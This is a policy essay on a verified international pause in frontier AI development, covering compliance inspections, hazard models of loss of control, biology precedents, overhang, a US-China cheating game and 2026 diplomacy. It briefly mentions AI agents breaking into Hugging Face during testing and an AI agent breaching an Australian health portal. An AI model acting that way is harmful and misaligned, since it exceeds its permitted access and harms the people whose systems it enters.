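Engineers try to let inspectors check compliance without seeing the underlying information. A company can hand over hashes instead of data, and an automated reviewer can report that code is compliant without showing it to anyone. The protected facility that re-runs the work is the weak point, because it has to receive the real data. Both sides could guard it and tightly limit how much data leaves. Stealing a trillion-parameter model would then be very slow, but the limit might not stop someone from leaking a useful training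 trick, which may take only a few sentences to describe.

Choussat and Khoja argue that inspections would expose little that a rival government couldn't already get easily, because employees of AI companies change jobs, researchers publish their work, and spies can bribe staff or hack the networks. This is plausible for training methods but less so for military secrets. Companies would also object to giving away secrets that a rival now has to work to steal.

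Plan A would make most research public. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this because people could learn which developments are frightening and stop them. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* compares it with two more secretive arrangements, in which auditors would work for long periods cut off from the outside world. In one, they could send out agreed safety information, and in the other, almost nothing.

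| Arrangement | Progress that secret projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Publish training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Release only agreed safety findings | 24% | 40% |
| Release almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

Each leak figure is a simple average of two numbers. With full publication, the post assumes that 67% of progress in algorithms and data leaks, along with 10% of model weights, which gives an average of about 38%. These inputs are one team's guesses, but they show what each arrangement gives up. The most secretive arrangement would protect algorithms best but leave the public unable to judge whether the regulators were doing their job.

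The middle arrangement looks easier to negotiate because neither government would have to publish its companies' methods. For it to work, the two sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as a safety finding, and auditors would have to accept months or years of isolation. Full publication would avoid both problems, but the companies would lose valuable property and might demand compensation.

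Governments can try some of these methods before they agree on a pause. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends using export controls as a test, because American officials already have reason to check where exported chips are and who is using them. The American think tank IFP wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures jointly. The two countries could begin with a modest trial in which each inspected one civilian data centre in the other, which would show how much each was willing to let the other see.

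## Whether a temporary pause lowers the total risk

Even if inspections worked and every country kept to a pause, existing AI systems would still be dangerous, and developers would eventually resume building stronger ones. The pause would lower the total risk only if people used it to make those later systems safer, and if that gain outweighed the danger during the pause.

### Adding up the danger month by month

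The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts this trade-off into an equation:

risk per month = (risk from having a model + risk from each step up in capability) × e^(−safety knowledge)

The risk is a hazard, the chance each month that people irreversibly lose control of AI if they have not already lost it.

- **Risk from having a model** depends on how capable the best existing model is. It continues for as long as people run that model, even if nobody trains a better one.
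- **Risk from each step up** comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much capability developers add that month, so it is zero during a pause.
- **Safety knowledge** is what people have learned about aligning, understanding and testing AI, measured by the protection it gives. Each additional 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves both risks, for later models as well as the current one.

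Adding up the monthly hazards gives a cumulative hazard, which converts into a probability:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−cumulative hazard)

Gan applies this to the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when the models are most capable and improving fastest.

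If developers pause for a year at the start and continue safety research at the usual rate, what they learn multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. The cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.49, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 39%. Running the existing model for the extra year adds 0.018 to the hazard, which raises the chance to 40%.

This result is not evidence that a pause would work, because Gan took the 75% and the 40% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and then chose the productivity of safety research that would turn one into the other. The 40% was also the group's judgment of what its proposed limit on each company's risk would achieve, not what a pause would achieve.

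Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. If it helps half as much as Gan assumes, the chance of catastrophe with the same pause is 57%. If it doesn't help at all, the chance is about 76%, slightly higher than with no pause.

Doubting that safety research works is a very good reason to reject a pause. The 75% starting figure matters less, because if development at full speed carried a 10% risk instead, the pause would still reduce it to just under 4%.

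### What people could do with the time

The benefit also depends on what developers do with the compute they would have used to build stronger models. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because developers learn from watching the models they already run. The other half grows with compute, but with diminishing returns. His assumptions give these results for a one-year pause at the start:

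| Use of the freed compute | Speed of safety learning | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | Usual | 75% |
| All compute serves customers | Half the usual | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual share | Usual | 40% |
| All of it goes to safety research | 2.2 times the usual | 15% |

A halt that allowed companies only to serve customers would be the easiest kind to audit, but by this estimate it would waste much of the time. Moving researchers and chips to safety research during the halt would do far more, provided the field could absorb them. That is doubtful unless AI agents did much of the research, because the field has only several hundred full-time technical researchers.

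Some safety research takes months however many chips researchers have, such as testing whether the effect of alignment training lasts through months of further training. In a race, developers release the next model before they finish this research.

Governments could use a pause to count chips, train inspectors and pass laws. In Gan's equation, safety knowledge comes only from research, so the equation may understate the benefit of a pause. But legislators who no longer feel any urgency might do nothing.

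A pause would also give the public a say in decisions that a few companies now make. A two-year pause starting in January 2027, for example, would include the next American presidential election. Some people would value that even if the risk stayed the same, though voters might choose to go faster.

### What two pauses in biology produced

Biologists have twice stopped a line of research because they feared an accident. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer-causing viruses.

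About 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment, but not to do the most dangerous experiments. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, but researchers still had to develop these bacteria. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded.

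The pause lasted only about seven months, but it produced a specific safety technique and a system of rules. It also did little harm to medicine, since scientists had made human insulin in bacteria by 1978. Nobody has traced an outbreak to the experiments that Asilomar allowed, and the NIH soon began to relax its rules. That record is equally consistent with effective precautions and with a danger that was small from the start.

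The second pause produced less than the first. In October 2014, after American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, known as gain-of-function research. The pause stopped 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, but officials later exempted ten of them.

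A consulting firm wrote a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages, but poor data on laboratory accidents made the likelihood of an outbreak hard to estimate. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and added an extra review for the riskiest proposals. Officials sent only a few projects to that review over the next five years, and auditors complained that the criteria were unclear. In May 2025 President Trump again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

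The biologists at Asilomar knew what they needed and could develop it without doing the forbidden experiments. The officials in 2014 wanted an agreed measure of risk and did not get one in three years. An AI pause would resemble Asilomar if researchers spent it on known problems, such as securing model weights or repairing failures they can already measure. It would resemble the 2014 pause if it could end only when everyone agreed how dangerous the next model was. The commercial pressure to resume was far weaker in both earlier pauses than it is in AI.

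### The jump when a pause ends

Critics worry most that capabilities will jump when a long pause ends, because of the chips and ideas that pile up in the meantime, which they call an overhang. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists this jump among many ways a pause could backfire. He thinks explosive progress after a pause could be riskier than steady progress, and that people would miss the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

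Gan's assumptions show how large the jump could be. He assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. If developers pause at the start of his 18-month period and then restart at full speed, the timetable changes as follows:

| Length of pause | Compute at restart | Time from restart to expert level | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 18 months | None |
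| 1 year | 4× | 11 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 16× | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 64× | 3.6 months | 22 months |
| 5 years | 1,024× | 1 month | 43 months |

A one-year pause therefore delays expert-level AI by less than half a year. In practice compute might grow more slowly, because investors would have less reason to build data centres if nobody could train a better model.

In Gan's calculations, a pause lowers the risk despite the overhang. *Agreements Have a Clock*, his companion paper, simulates two countries that pause and do safety research while their compute keeps growing. The chance of catastrophe is 80% if they race, 27% if they pause for one year, 7% if they pause for two and 2.3% if they pause for three. But those figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. If the second country's development stays dangerous, a two-year pause reduces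 the chance only from 99% to 79%.

Gan's equation also leaves out the critics' main worry, which is the speed of progress after a pause. Developers who covered 18 months of progress in one month would have little chance to test each model or to notice that a safety method had stopped working. But in the equation, the danger of a step depends on how far capability moves, not how fast. The equation even makes a rapid restart look safer in one respect, because people spend less time with each dangerous model.

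Limiting the speed of development after a pause would solve much of the overhang problem. Gan calculates that after a one-year pause, a developer could follow the original 18-month schedule with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety research and serving customers. The overhang is therefore a strong argument against lifting all restrictions at once, but a weaker one against pausing.

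### Pausing early or late

When a pause starts matters as well as how long it lasts. Gan values a month of waiting as

value = knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still

At the start of his period this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The value falls as development goes on, because less danger remains to prevent and the existing model is more dangerous. It turns negative after about 16 of the 18 months, which means a pause that late would add to the risk. Just before the end, running the existing model for a month would carry more than a 40% chance of catastrophe.

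Pausing at the start would remain worthwhile at a much higher level of risk from the existing model, up to about an 11% chance of catastrophe every month, other things being equal. People still do a good part of AI research, so today's frontier models probably fall short of Gan's starting point, and his figures don't apply directly to a pause in 2027.

One argument for delaying a pause is that safety researchers may need stronger models to study. This is why Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. Bostrom expects moderate safety progress until developers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent, then a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, because researchers could test the actual system and have it help with their work. After a year or so, the easy gains would run out. He advises developing such a system quickly, then pausing, often for a few months to a few years,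 before deploying it widely.

Gan tested this idea by assuming that safety research became three times as productive over the period. It was still best to start a one-year pause immediately. The best time to start moved to the ninth month only when Gan also assumed that half of what researchers learned early became useless for the final models. Even then, waiting lowered the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%.

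Bostrom and Gan disagree partly because they place the danger at different times. In Bostrom's main calculations, the catastrophe happens when developers launch the system, whereas in Gan's a model can cause one at any time after it exists. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, which favours Gan's approach. Bostrom also tries a version in which the world becomes more dangerous during the final pause, and the best pause in that version is shorter.

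Bostrom warns that a premature pause may look pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it would help more. But a government that aimed for the perfect moment could easily miss it. In Gan's example, AI covers the second half of the distance to expert level in about three months, which is less time than many governments need to agree on a policy.

### What delay costs people alive today

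Bostrom's paper is mainly about the harm of waiting. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because about 170,000 people die every day and a safe superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. If AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Developing superintelligence would therefore raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of dying in the attempt is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

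That calculation offers only a choice between launching now and never launching. When waiting makes AI safer, Bostrom's simplest formula for timing implies that people should stop waiting once the risk falls to

acceptable risk = (death rate now − death rate afterwards) / (death rate now + rate of safety progress)

He sets the present death rate at 2.5% a year, one divided by 40, and the later one at about 0.07%. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the acceptable risk is about 19%. The formula gives the following best delays:

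| Risk if launched today | Safety improves 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is pointless when safety progress is slow, unless the risk is extreme, and it soon becomes unnecessary when progress is fast. Bostrom adds that caring less about the distant future justifies a longer delay in the simplest case, as does valuing the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth, while expecting a much better life after superintelligence justifies a shorter one.

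The 2.5% death rate overstates how many people would die during a delay. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the world's population. The real rate is lower than 2.5% because the population is fairly young and most deaths are decades away. With the real rate, the acceptable risk in the 10% column falls from 19% to about 6%, and someone who starts from a 20% risk should wait roughly a decade instead of eight months.

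Waiting would do even less harm if medicine slowed ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this could push back the best date for developing superintelligence by as much as 50 years. A pause on frontier training could still let medical researchers use existing AI, so some of the medical benefits could continue.

Some people also lose more from delay than others. By Bostrom's formula, if safety improves 10% a year, someone who expects to live another 10 years should accept a risk of up to 48%, while someone who expects to live another 60 should accept at most 13%. He argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

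The commercial cost is smaller. Gan considers a strict plan in which a developer spends a year only on safety research, then puts all its spare compute into safety until AI reaches expert level. Customers get nothing for two and a half years, but they lose only 13% of the value of AI services over five years, because the services are worth far more at the end of that period.

Jones also studied the trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), a paper he wrote before his work on safety spending. In its simplest example, AI raises incomes by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of destroying humanity. Society can stop using it at any time, keep the income it has gained and face no further risk from AI. The best time to stop is when

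value of a year of life / a year's consumption = growth rate / yearly risk

The right-hand side is 10% / 1% = 10. Jones puts the left-hand side at about 6 today, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, the left-hand side takes 40 years to reach 10, by which time the accumulated chance of extinction is 33%. Under another standard assumption, the value of extra income falls faster, and society should stop after four or five years, with an accumulated risk of about 4%.

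Bostrom notes that in Jones's work, the tolerable risk is much higher if AI also lowers death rates. People who expect AI mainly to bring wealth therefore have much less reason to hurry than people who expect it to save their lives. Jones's simple example can't show whether a pause helps, because the yearly risk in it never falls.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he reaches 65, so he is one of the people whose interests Bostrom counts. This criticism is partly unfair, because Bostrom supports a pause at the last stage and says his analysis does not by itself justify any policy.

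### Counting people not yet born

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. In a note to the forum version, he says he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk but left it for later. He apparently also wrote, in a reply to readers on LessWrong, that he would not argue that counting only the living is correct. In 2003 he showed that very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delay lowers existential risk.

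Extinction would prevent all future lives, while a delay of a few years would barely reduce their number. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should therefore ignore ordinary deaths and compare AI with other threats to the species, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) makes this kind of comparison, and Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so giving them safer methods might encourage them to launch AGI sooner.

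Suppose, purely for illustration, that those other threats have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year and that safe superintelligence would remove them. Safety work again cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, and the living face Bostrom's death rates. The risk at which people should stop waiting then depends on how much weight they give to future generations:

| Weight on future generations | AI risk at which to stop waiting |
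|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| The same as everyone alive now, taken together | 11% |
| Ten times as much | 2.9% |
| A hundred times as much | 1.2% |
| Only future generations count | 0.9% |

If the initial risk is 20%, someone who counts only the living would wait eight months, and someone who counts only future generations would wait 29 years. They can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether a ten-year pause is far too long or far too short.

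If the other threats continued to pose a risk of 0.1% a year, they would probably destroy humanity within a thousand years. On these assumptions, people who care most about the distant future should want a long pause but not a permanent ban.

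## Whether rival states would keep to a pause

A government that would like a long pause may still refuse to join one, or break it, if it expects its rival to cheat. Whether the United States and China would join and keep to a pause depends on how much each could gain from a secret advance, how likely the other is to notice, and whether it would notice in time to respond.

### The two-country game

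In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan gives each country the following payoffs for one round of decisions. Higher numbers are better.

| The country's choice | Its rival pauses | Its rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

He assigns a value of 4 to strategic control, roughly the power to dictate terms to the other country, and a value of 1 to everything else about surviving. The countries split control equally if both pause or both advance, and a country that advances alone gets all of it. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful secret advance is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

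Two rival states are both better off if they pause together than if they both race. But each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so without monitoring both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Detection can change the result. If a country discovers the breach in time and resumes its own development, the cheater ends up in a race worth 1.0 instead of getting 3.2. Cheating then stops paying once

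chance of timely detection = (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

This requirement is surprisingly low, but it covers only what would discourage a government that calculates as Gan assumes. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

Repetition can also discourage cheating. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in Mint that governments would face the same choice repeatedly, so a cheater could lose more from the end of cooperation than it gained at first. With Gan's payoffs, if one breach ended cooperation for good, a government would gain nothing by cheating if it valued each round at least 32% as much as the one before. But this assumes there is another round, and a government that reached superintelligence first might never need its rival's cooperation again. So repetition gives more reason to expect governments to avoid small violations than to forgo a breakout.

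Monitoring also doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each government expects the other to race, neither gains by pausing alone, even after both have signed.

### How long a follower needs to catch up

Suppose the country that is ahead keeps to the pause while the other secretly advances. In Gan's model the follower makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader. The leader's help closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month, so it shrinks as the follower gets closer. By the end, the follower has to rely almost entirely on its own research. A paused leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. If the follower had been keeping pace before the pause,

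catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

The variable u compares progress from the leader's help with progress from the follower's own research when the pause begins. If u is 3.9, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, twice its initial lag.

Nobody has measured how much a follower's progress depends on learning from the leader. Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's figures, a six-month lead and 12 months to catch up during a pause, and calculated that the follower must initially get 81% of its progress from the leader. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months, and one that also had as much compute as the leader would take 4.4 months. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, which would fit a follower that relies much less on the leader than Gan's does.

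A leader can lengthen the follower's catch-up time by guarding its methods. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Plan A would shorten the catch-up time by making research public.

### The agreement clock

Data centres keep growing during a pause, so a secret project that starts later has more chips. If compute doubles every six months, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, which leaves the leader less time to respond to a breach.

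To make up for the lost time, inspectors have to find a breach faster. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times a month that it would expose a secret project:

monitoring needed = 0.383 / months available to respond

The value of 0.383 gives a 32% chance of timely detection. The formula requires 0.032 findings a month at the start of the pause and 0.067 after two years.

Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. At Gan's price of 27 per unit, either would accept at most 1.5 / 27 = 0.056 findings a month. That is enough to deter a breach only while the other country has at least 6.9 months to respond. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which monitoring that would deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

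| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can be sustained |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has the leader's compute and relies on its own research | Never |

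Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. In Gan's example of a three-year pause, the 31.8 months for cheaper monitoring is the point after which a cheater could no longer overtake the leader before the planned restart. The game stops applying then, but the pause does not collapse.

The inputs are illustrative, and Gan says that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control. The dates are also very sensitive to his other choices. When he replaces the game's chances of catastrophe with those from his hazard model, in which a race carries an 80% risk, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than resume development, so its threat to resume is not credible. If full-speed development carries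 a 25% risk instead, cooperation ends almost as soon as it begins, because there is less to gain from it.

Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader gives the follower a decisive advantage. In his own simulation it might not, because the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches expert-level AI first. If compute keeps growing, a pause that is safe to sign may not be safe two years later, and this general point is more reliable than the specific dates.

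Gan's formulas suggest that cooperation in a five-year pause like Plan A's would last only about three years, even if monitoring cost half what he assumes. For cooperation to last all five years, monitoring would have to cost roughly a sixth of what he assumes. Plan A would also pause at the level of top human experts, where research in his model is ten times as fast as at the start of his example, with the same compute. Negotiators could respond by tightening inspections every year or bringing the restart forward, but limiting the growth of data centres would deal with the cause.

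The Berkeley researchers' claim that a pause could last a decade or more conflicts less with Gan's model than it seems to, because their hardwired pause stops the production of training chips, so a secret project would not gain more chips each year. It could still gain from better algorithms, and Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that cheating could become easier to hide as training gets more efficient.

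Suppose the stock of training chips stays constant and better algorithms help a cheater as much as extra chips would. By Gan's formulas, cooperation would last about two years if algorithms improved threefold a year, and about six if they improved 1.5-fold. With the slower improvement and monitoring at half the cost, it would last nearly eleven years. Phasing out old chips would make it last longer. Cooperation could therefore last a decade, but only if algorithms improve slowly, monitoring is cheap, and governments are patient enough to keep paying for it.

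### AI breakout time

Catch-up time measures how far a country is behind its rival. AI breakout time is how long a skilled, well-funded team that broke an agreement would need to get from the best AI the agreement allows to AI that could take control from people or help someone kill millions. The idea is modelled on the breakout time in the nuclear deal with Iran.

A pause at a lower capability level gives more warning because weaker models are less help in building their successors. Suppose a secret project has a copy of the best permitted model and 1% of the chips that a leading developer uses for research, and its chip supply doubles every six months. In Gan's model, the project would need about 51 months to reach expert level if the pause began when AI could fully automate software engineering, but about 18 months if it began halfway between that point and expert level.

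Nobody can calculate AI breakout time from an inventory, the way officials could for Iran's nuclear program, so cautious negotiators might aim for an estimated three years in the hope that the true figure is at least one. They could also allow more capable models in exchange for tighter limits on how many chips anyone may hold.

The permitted level would have to change with circumstances. If someone published a much more efficient way to train models, governments would need to lower the level or take chips out of use to regain the lost time. They might also have to order developers to delete their strongest models. Such an order would be hard to enforce, because developers could hide copies, and pointless if an equally capable open-weight model was already in circulation.

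A low level would also cost more, because people would lose useful products and safety researchers would have weaker models to work with.

### How to respond to a breach

The response to an alleged breach has to deter cheating without doing too much damage if the allegation is wrong. Gan assumes that every finding is true, but real inspectors would make mistakes. Suppose a country has a 2% chance of cheating in a given year, and inspectors catch half of all breaches but raise a false alarm in 3% of the years when nobody cheats. About three quarters of their alarms would be false.

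**Resuming development** needs no permission and stops the cheater from gaining a large lead. But it restarts the race that the pause was meant to prevent, possibly because of a false alarm. The threat to resume is also weaker if a country can't carry it out quickly. After several years of a hardwired pause, an honest government might have few training chips left, while the cheater has kept a secret stock.

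**Sanctions** are less dangerous and easier to reverse, but they are slow. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran did not accept an interim deal until November 2013. A secret AI project that needed six months would be finished long before sanctions that slow had worked. Sanctions would deter better if governments agreed on them in advance and applied them automatically. The United States could hurt China by withholding chips, and China could hurt the United States by withholding minerals such as gallium and germanium, though both countries would suffer. China had suspended a ban on exporting these minerals to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

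In the two-country game, deterring cheating requires a 32% chance of detection. Sanctions that cut a detected cheater's payoff from 1.0 to 0.5 would lower that to 26%, and cutting the payoff to zero would lower it to 22%. Harsher punishment can therefore only partly replace better inspections.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states use the threat of **sabotage** to deter one another from seeking AI dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect a government that saw a rival about to gain dominance to try to disable the project, since waiting could leave it defenceless. It could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them. If every government knows that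 its rivals can do this, none has much reason to seek dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists between the leading AI powers.

To make deterrence under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) more stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments agree on what would provoke each step of escalation, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections would help governments avoid attacking harmless projects. MAIM doesn't require a treaty or trust, and it could strengthen a pause because the threat of attack would deter anyone thinking of breaking it.

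The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in several ways. A nuclear attack would be obvious, but a government might not know how close a rival's AI project was to a dangerous level. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney (2025), among others, doubt in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* that MAIM would deter as reliably as the nuclear doctrine. A developer can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy, or spread the work among protected sites. A government that feared sabotage might hide its project better, and a rival that feared losing the ability to sabotage it might strike early. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary.

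Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would risk nuclear war, so it is the least believable threat and the worst response to an uncertain alarm. Covert sabotage is a more plausible way to gain time. In Gan's example, delaying a secret project by three months would raise the response time at month 24 from 5.7 months to 8.7, enough to keep cooperation worthwhile. But the government responsible would have to avoid retaliation, which is hard to guarantee.

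### The politics at the end of 2026

Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's essay in September calling for slower development. President Trump said the next day that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had also asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to chips, so the Chinese statements reject a slowdown on American terms. They do not show how Beijing would respond to an offer that bound both countries equally. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States kept denying China compute.

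The two governments nonetheless held their first AI dialogue shortly before Xi's visit to Washington that month, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After the summit, the White House announced regular talks, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcement did not make clear which incidents would qualify. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

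In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says the two countries would likely use the channel if, for example, an AI agent broke into websites in either country. Australia says an OpenAI agent has already breached one of its government health portals. Triolo adds that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to share those reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

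A channel for rival states to discuss incidents could support a pause, though it falls far short of one. Officials who received an inspection report that raised suspicions could ask the other state for an explanation within hours instead of treating every alarm as a breach. Washington and Moscow began using a hotline in 1963, nine years before their first agreement to limit their nuclear missiles.

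Treasury Secretary Bessent set out American aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. He did not present the talks as a way to slow development.

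Trump announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, where they also reached their understanding on military AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that this was a new move for him but that he gave no details. According to Frudd, he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but none that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at the summit he had also opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

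On the day Trump announced the guardrails, Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. In its account of the summit, China promised more cooperation on AI but announced no limit on development. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the two countries might not be able to agree on much more than the modest results of the September summit. He thinks China is close enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

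These statements matter for Gan's game because he assumes both governments believe that a race raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 40%. If they thought a race was no more dangerous than a pause, each would gain only 0.6 from cooperating instead of 1.5, and cheating would be more tempting. If monitoring is as burdensome as he assumes, an agreement would then work only if they had about 49 months to respond to a breach, instead of 6.9. By most estimates, the United States leads China by less than a year.
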